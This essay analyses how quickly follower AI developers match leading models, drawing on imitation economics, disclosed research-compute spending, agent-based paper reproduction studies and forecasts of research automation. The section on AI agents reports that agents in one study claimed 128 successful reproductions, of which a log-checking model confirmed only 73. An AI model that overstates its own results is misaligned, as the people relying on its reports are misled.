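The most obvious saving is on ideas that fail. If one idea in five works and each costs $1 million to test, the inventor pays $5 million on average to find a good one. A follower who already knows which one works pays $1 million to get it running. DeepSeek's R1 paper, for example, described two methods that the company had tried and abandoned, so readers could avoid both.

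A follower also knows what it is aiming for. The leader had to decide which abilities were worth pursuing and guess how far a method would take it. Once the leader releases its model, followers can look up its scores, test it with their own questions and drop experiments that aren't bringing them closer to matching it.

Knowing that a method has worked for a rival mostly saves followers time. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and would be worth $150 million if it worked. A manager who gives it a 50% chance expects a return of $75 million and turns it down. After a rival has succeeded, the chance may look more like 90%, so the expected return rises to $135 million and the manager approves the run. It still costs $100 million, but it starts sooner. Cottier was estimating this kind of effect when he guessed that GPT-3 had sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months.

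### Two-thirds of the cost

Economists measured the savings from imitation long before language models existed. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first such study in 1981, which Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They studied 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, comparing the innovator's cost of bringing each product to market with the cost of bringing out a legal imitation. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovators estimated the imitation costs for the other 14.

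On average, imitation cost 65% as much as innovation and took 70% as long. For about half the products, though, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield says this was often because the innovator had know-how from making related products, which rivals could not get from a patent.

Patents did little to stop imitators. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The increase was about 30% for drugs but only 7% for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

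The 65% average includes the costs of factories and marketing as well as research. If factories and marketing made up half of the innovator's costs and the imitator had to pay as much for them, the imitator's research would have cost only 30% as much as the innovator's (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65). Imitating research alone may therefore cost less than 65% as much as the original research.

The time ratio is measured from the day the imitator begins its research, whereas a lag is measured from the day the innovator launches the product. If OpenAI had spent a year developing o1, an average imitator starting on launch day would have needed 8.4 months. DeepSeek matched o1-preview 4.3 months after its launch, so by this standard it either started about four months before the launch or worked unusually fast. It had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, earlier in 2024, so an early start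 probably explains at least part of the difference.

### How quickly do rivals find out?

Rivals can start early if they hear what the leader is working on. In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how fast ideas spread and finds longer delays between firms, of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Longer delays are to be expected with this method, because a citation appears only after the second firm has used the idea and written it up.

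In a 2001 study of 46 major products introduced between 1887 and 1986, Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured how long it took competitors to begin entering the market after the first seller. The interval fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced from 1967 onwards. They attributed the fall partly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms.

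AI followers catch up faster than any of these figures suggest. The best open-weight models are four to six months behind, so their developers match a leading model in less time than the average firm in Mansfield's survey took to learn how a rival's product worked. One likely reason is that anyone can test a new model on the day it goes on sale, whereas a chemical company's competitors can't inspect its plant. AI companies also work on shorter cycles. Information that took 12 to 18 months to leak would be of little use to a follower today, because the leader would have released several newer models by then.

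### A firm has to do research to copy research

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm cannot simply live off other firms' research. Doing research produces new knowledge, but it also teaches a firm to recognise, understand and use what others have found. They called this ability absorptive capacity. In their model, a firm gains useful knowledge z as follows:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

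Here M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research and θ is the share of R that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The firm can absorb only a share γ of the leaked research and T combined, and γ rises as the firm does more of its own research.

For example, suppose the rivals do 10 units of research, half of it leaks out, and T is zero. A firm that does one unit of research and can absorb 20% of what leaks gains 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 units of knowledge. If a second unit of research raises its absorption to 35%, it gains 2 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.75. The second unit therefore adds 1.75 units of knowledge, 0.75 of which come from understanding more of the rivals' work. A firm that did no research would gain little, however much leaked.

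Mansfield also reports evidence that firms and countries that spend more on research tend to be quicker to adopt other people's technology. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because spending and speed could have a common cause, such as good managers. The theory also fits what happened in AI, where the companies that had reasoning models within six months of o1-preview were already doing serious research.

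### What followers spend on experiments

If copying were nearly free, followers would need few experiments and would spend most of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked this for MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations:

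cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H800 chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁴ operations take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million. Denain and Wu used ranges for utilisation and price, and allowed three months between spending on a model and releasing it.

| Company | Period of spending | All research compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
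|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |

OpenAI's figures are the least reliable. They come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. OpenAI had also spread part of its research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If OpenAI meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be 8%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

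MiniMax and Z.ai thus spent 77% and 88% of their research compute on something other than final runs, which is strong evidence that copying is not nearly free. It is less clear whether followers need fewer experiments than leaders. MiniMax's share for final runs is more than twice OpenAI's, as one would expect of an imitator, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models, and falls to about 12% without them. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

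"Everything else" includes experiments, data generation, failed jobs and idle chip time. Some of this spending probably went on getting other companies' methods to work, as Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted. A company with a large experiment budget may therefore still be copying a lot, because copying itself costs money.

For every dollar spent on final training, OpenAI spent $10.40 on all research compute, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. By this rough measure, Z.ai's costs were 78% of OpenAI's and MiniMax's were 42%, on either side of Mansfield's average of 65%. But in total, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent only 3 to 4% as much as OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because OpenAI was developing more kinds of model, including some it had yet to release, and the other two companies were not at the frontier. The cost of matching one OpenAI model a few months later is probably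 between these extremes, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

The split may also have changed since 2025, as budgets have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### From market value to months

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites a paper which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in other firms' research would multiply the firm's value by 1.6 to 2. Ho doubts that an effect of this size could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

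The estimate can't be turned into a lag, though. Market value reflects expected profits, and a company can profit from a rival's ideas without matching its best model, for example by cutting its own costs. The estimate also doesn't measure how long the benefit takes to arrive. And it describes the effect of small changes in research spending, so applying it to a tenfold difference is little better than guessing.

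### Can AI agents do the copying?

AI agents that write and run code could make imitation cheaper by doing some of the follower's engineering. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result for the agents to reproduce, and set how closely the agents had to match it and how much chip time they could use.

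| What the papers' authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

The last row is closest to a follower's position, since leaders seldom release code for their best models. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code, though the papers and rules were different.

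Many of the agents' failures look avoidable. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the method itself but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their chip budget on average. The agents also claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that inspected their logs confirmed 73.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents would probably do better than those they tested. Scores on some older tests have risen fast. On CORE-Bench's hardest tasks, agents rerun the original authors' code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top score on these tasks was 21% in 2024 and that a late-2025 model reached 78%. The test's maintainers then declared it solved. Training for the task also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained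 a model with only 27 billion parameters to direct coding agents, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not trained on.

Even the strongest models rarely reproduce a whole experiment in other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Most of the tasks require specialised simulation software. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on average but fully reproduced only 13 experiments, or 14%. Kimi K3 scored 49% and fully reproduced seven. Both were better at building and running a simulation than at producing results that supported the original paper's claim. An OpenAI model did much of the marking, which might have favoured OpenAI's agents. The tasks also provide little direct evidence about copying AI methods, where the software is more uniform.

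Agents can still check many papers quickly. In a 19-day event run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. But different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a follower would have to check a successful reproduction before building on it.

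A confirmed reproduction in RECLAIM cost $66, including the failed attempts. That is very cheap, but the researchers picked the smallest experiment that supported each paper's main claim and excluded any that needed more than 96 chip-hours. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 used about 1,500 times that many. Followers often most need to know whether a method still works at that scale, and an agent can't find out without the chips.

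Agents mainly save labour, which is the smaller part of the costs. Chip time made up 78% of RECLAIM's costs, even with such small experiments. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on everything else combined. Even if agents replaced all their staff for free, these companies would save less than half of their costs. Agents could save more if they also chose better experiments, but tests of reproduction don't measure that, or what an agent can do when the leader has published no paper.

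## Will past rates of catching up hold as AI does more of the research?

The lags measured since 2023 come from years in which people did most AI research. If AI models take over much of that work, the company with the best model could improve it faster than rivals improve theirs, then use the better model to go faster still. To judge whether it would pull away, forecasters have to estimate the lag when research speeds up, which sets the leader's head start. They also have to estimate the leakage rate, meaning what share of the leader's advances reaches followers and how soon. A lead of a few months can grow if little leaks, but if nearly everything leaks within weeks, followers speed up along with the leader.

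### What forecasters assume

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research. In the scenario, its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. That was a good forecast. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was roughly four to six months behind, and Meta and xAI were almost seven months behind. However, one company stays ahead in the scenario, whereas the real lead has changed hands many times.

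In *AI 2027*, know-how reaches China through spies rather than at a fixed leakage rate. The spies pass on research secrets for years, and in February 2027 they also steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. The theft gives China's DeepCent a better model at once and speeds up its later work, because the stolen model does research. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. Then the Americans catch the last spy and tighten chip controls, and the lag is expected to grow again.

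Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American think tank RAND, puts a number on leakage. His model compares two economies rather than two laboratories, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He estimates the fastest rate at which a technology gap could feed on itself as follows:

λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the yearly growth of AI software efficiency on a logarithmic scale, or a doubling every six months. Automated research multiplies that growth by m, which he sets at 4. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of an economy's technology (s = 0.5), and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress never reaches followers (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. At that rate, ignoring the rest of the model, a gap doubles in about 17 months.

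The gap's doubling time depends heavily on θ, the share of the leader's extra progress that leaks to followers. The gap would take more than three years to double if 90% leaked, and four months if nothing did. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity, and the measured lags can't be used to improve on this figure because they show when a follower reached a level, not how much it got from the leader. The formula also gives the gap's yearly growth, whereas the model multiplies λ by the gap's current size, so the two match only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good. Sytsma uses the result only as the top of a wide range, and at the bottom of that range gaps halve in a little over two years.

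Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats the spread of technology to other countries as the strongest objection to a runaway lead, but does not estimate how fast it would happen. It argues that preventing this spread would take a large, coordinated effort. Even the graph in OpenAI's o1 announcement made similar models easier to build. Companies also want to sell their best products abroad. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robot, so the robots would be in Germany from the start. The essay says nobody knows how fast technology will spread once AI can do most human work.

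*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* is more confident that a leader could keep its advantage. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world.) It argues that technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. During the Industrial Revolution, imitators had decades to copy from a whole economy, but an AI company could keep its ideas to itself for the few years that mattered. The lag of four to six months measured for open-weight models is near the bottom of the 0.3-to-3-year range.

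### The same lag, a bigger gap

At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points. If that pace doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would be a gap of 9.3 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares a similar effect between rich and poor economies to cyclists in the Tour de France. When the riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows while the time between them stays the same.

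The lag stays at four months only if followers speed up as well. If the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year while followers continue at 14, then after one year the gap is 18.7 points and the lag has doubled to eight months.

A follower's lag in months can shrink while the amount of progress it has to make up grows. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent goes from six months behind OpenBrain to two, but OpenBrain's methods improve 10 times as fast in June 2027 as they would with human researchers alone, and 25 times as fast in August. The scenario attributes about half of ordinary progress to growth in compute, which doesn't speed up, so overall progress is about 5 times as fast in June and 13 times in August. Two months at those speeds equal 10 to 26 months of progress at the old pace, compared with seven or eight for DeepCent's original six-month lag.

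No one has yet measured a pace of 28 points a year on ECI itself. The nearest evidence is METR's figure of about 29 points a year for Anthropic's models, which comes from Anthropic's own index.

### How much faster does AI make the leaders?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, so the capability gap could widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 he thought the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. *AI 2027* had assumed that AI would be making algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026.

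METR's figure is consistent with AI speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic also had more compute and may partly have been catching up with other companies. Companies can also report how much of their code or research their models produce, but that share doesn't measure how much faster they work. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, AI that writes all the code instantly makes the project only twice as fast. *AI 2027* allows for this bottleneck. OpenBrain's automated programmers do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. The fourfold figure is a guess, but the bottleneck is real, since AI companies already spend most of their research compute on experiments.

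Followers can use AI in their research too, and an open-weight model that is a few months old is still a capable assistant. In the scenario, OpenBrain's first research model doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and its second triples it. If half of ordinary progress comes from compute, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast with the first model and twice as fast with the second. A rival one model behind would therefore advance at three-quarters of the leader's speed, other things being equal. It would fall further behind, but more slowly than the leader's speedup alone might suggest.

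Leaks may be harder to speed up. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter says leaking and spying happen at an "ordinary human pace". If a company progressed ten times as fast as today, and a researcher took three months to leave it and explain a method to new colleagues, the method would by then be as outdated as one from two and a half years ago is now. The commenter also expects hacking a leader to become harder as its AI improves. But these limits apply less to stolen weights, which would deliver the results of all that research at once, or to followers that use their own AI systems to analyse a leader's products.

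Leaders could slow leakage further by keeping their best models to themselves, which Ho notes would make it hard for followers to distil from them. Anthropic has already restricted Mythos 5, and OpenBrain keeps its second research model in-house to concentrate on research. But Lambert argues that leaders need a clear advantage in the products they sell, because many customers would like to switch to cheaper open-weight models. A company that keeps its best model for research gives up some of that advantage, at least until the research leads to a better product.

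### More chips and private data

A growing gap in compute could lengthen the lag even if AI did little for research. Ho thinks the overall gap has not changed much so far, though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. American companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. Export controls and weaker domestic chips limit Chinese developers, although they can smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

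Lambert had expected the leaders' greater resources to widen their lead more obviously. He suggests the lead may have stayed small because performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, having 30 times a follower's compute gives a leader a score advantage only about one and a half times as large as having 10 times. A wider difference in compute would therefore lengthen the lag, but perhaps not dramatically.

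Data may become a bigger obstacle. According to Lambert, the skills developers compete on change every 12 to 18 months. Followers have kept up well in programming, where they can train on plenty of public code and a program can check the results. Leaders are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private. He expects open-weight models to struggle there, although he says there is little evidence yet. But followers don't have to create all their training material. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new practice environments, which followers often buy later at a steep discount. In those cases, part of the lag is the time followers spend waiting for the price to fall.

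### What could bring followers closer?

AI agents may make imitation cheaper. They can already reproduce some small experiments for less than $100 each, though followers still need chips to test whether a method works at full scale. Agents will shorten the lag only if they save followers more time than they save leaders. They might, because copying a known result is usually easier than finding a new one.

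Open publication by Chinese developers could also help followers. Lambert contrasts it with Silicon Valley, where researchers trade technical secrets with friends after work, but he is unsure how much the difference will matter in the long run. Leaders can read the same papers, so publication helps followers most when it saves them from repeating one another's experiments.

*AI 2027* imagines much closer cooperation, with the Chinese government making companies pool their researchers, data and chips. By August 2027 this gives DeepCent 10% of the world's AI compute, half as much as OpenBrain has. Real followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai are much further behind the leaders in compute. Pooling chips would probably help them more than sharing papers does, but Chinese developers still compete with one another.

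Leaders may also slow themselves down. If a leader stopped all research for a month while followers carried on as before, a four-month lag would shrink to three. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, made followers look closer than they would have if it had been released, but OpenAI kept the model and whatever it had learned from building it. Withholding a model can also hurt followers, because they can't train on its outputs if nobody outside the company can use it. A pause helps followers most if the leader stops research, including research by its own AI systems, and followers have other ways to improve.

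### Forecasts that disagree

Ho thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and could widen. He is less certain about the longer term, when China may make better chips. He quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said the gap may be "actually widening". Tang has a commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes the remark more credible, though it could also help him argue for more chips or funding.

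Lambert considers a lag of 6 to 9 months by far the most likely outcome for open-weight models. In February 2026, he thought the lag was holding steady at about six months. He thinks open-weight models would need a fundamental innovation to overtake the leaders, such as a way to combine separately trained expert models or a hundredfold fall in training costs.

Cloutier and colleagues are the most optimistic about followers. They describe a repeating cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and copy it. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write, especially with distillation. If their rule that catch-up time halves with each generation held once more, followers would need about two and a half months to match the first closed model of the next era. That rule rests on three weak data points, and even if it described the past correctly, it would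 not necessarily hold for a leader whose AI did most of its research. The cycle is more plausible than the rule, and it implies that followers should look furthest behind just after a new kind of model appears.

### What to look for in 2027

| Observation | Favours longer lags | Favours shorter lags |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5.2 | Not before late summer | By early spring |
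| Progress on ECI | The frontier speeds up and followers don't | Followers speed up more than the frontier |
| Private tests in law, accounting and healthcare | Followers are much further behind than in programming | Followers are about as close as in programming |
| Compute used for the best models | Leaders' training runs grow faster | Followers' training runs grow faster |
| Time from finishing a model to releasing it (lags are measured between releases) | Leaders release sooner | Leaders wait longer |
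| A major new method that its inventor keeps secret | Followers fail to reproduce it within a year | Several followers reproduce it within months |

The date when followers match Fable 5.2 will be the easiest evidence to check, but a single release could be lucky and would not explain why the lag had changed. Companies such as Meta and xAI have far more compute than most Chinese developers, so comparing the two groups will help to identify the cause. If Meta and xAI keep up with the leaders while the Chinese developers fall behind, a shortage of chips is the likelier cause. If Meta and xAI also fall behind, the leaders' unpublished methods or their use of AI in research would be a better explanation, particularly if the leaders' progress had sped up without a matching increase in compute.
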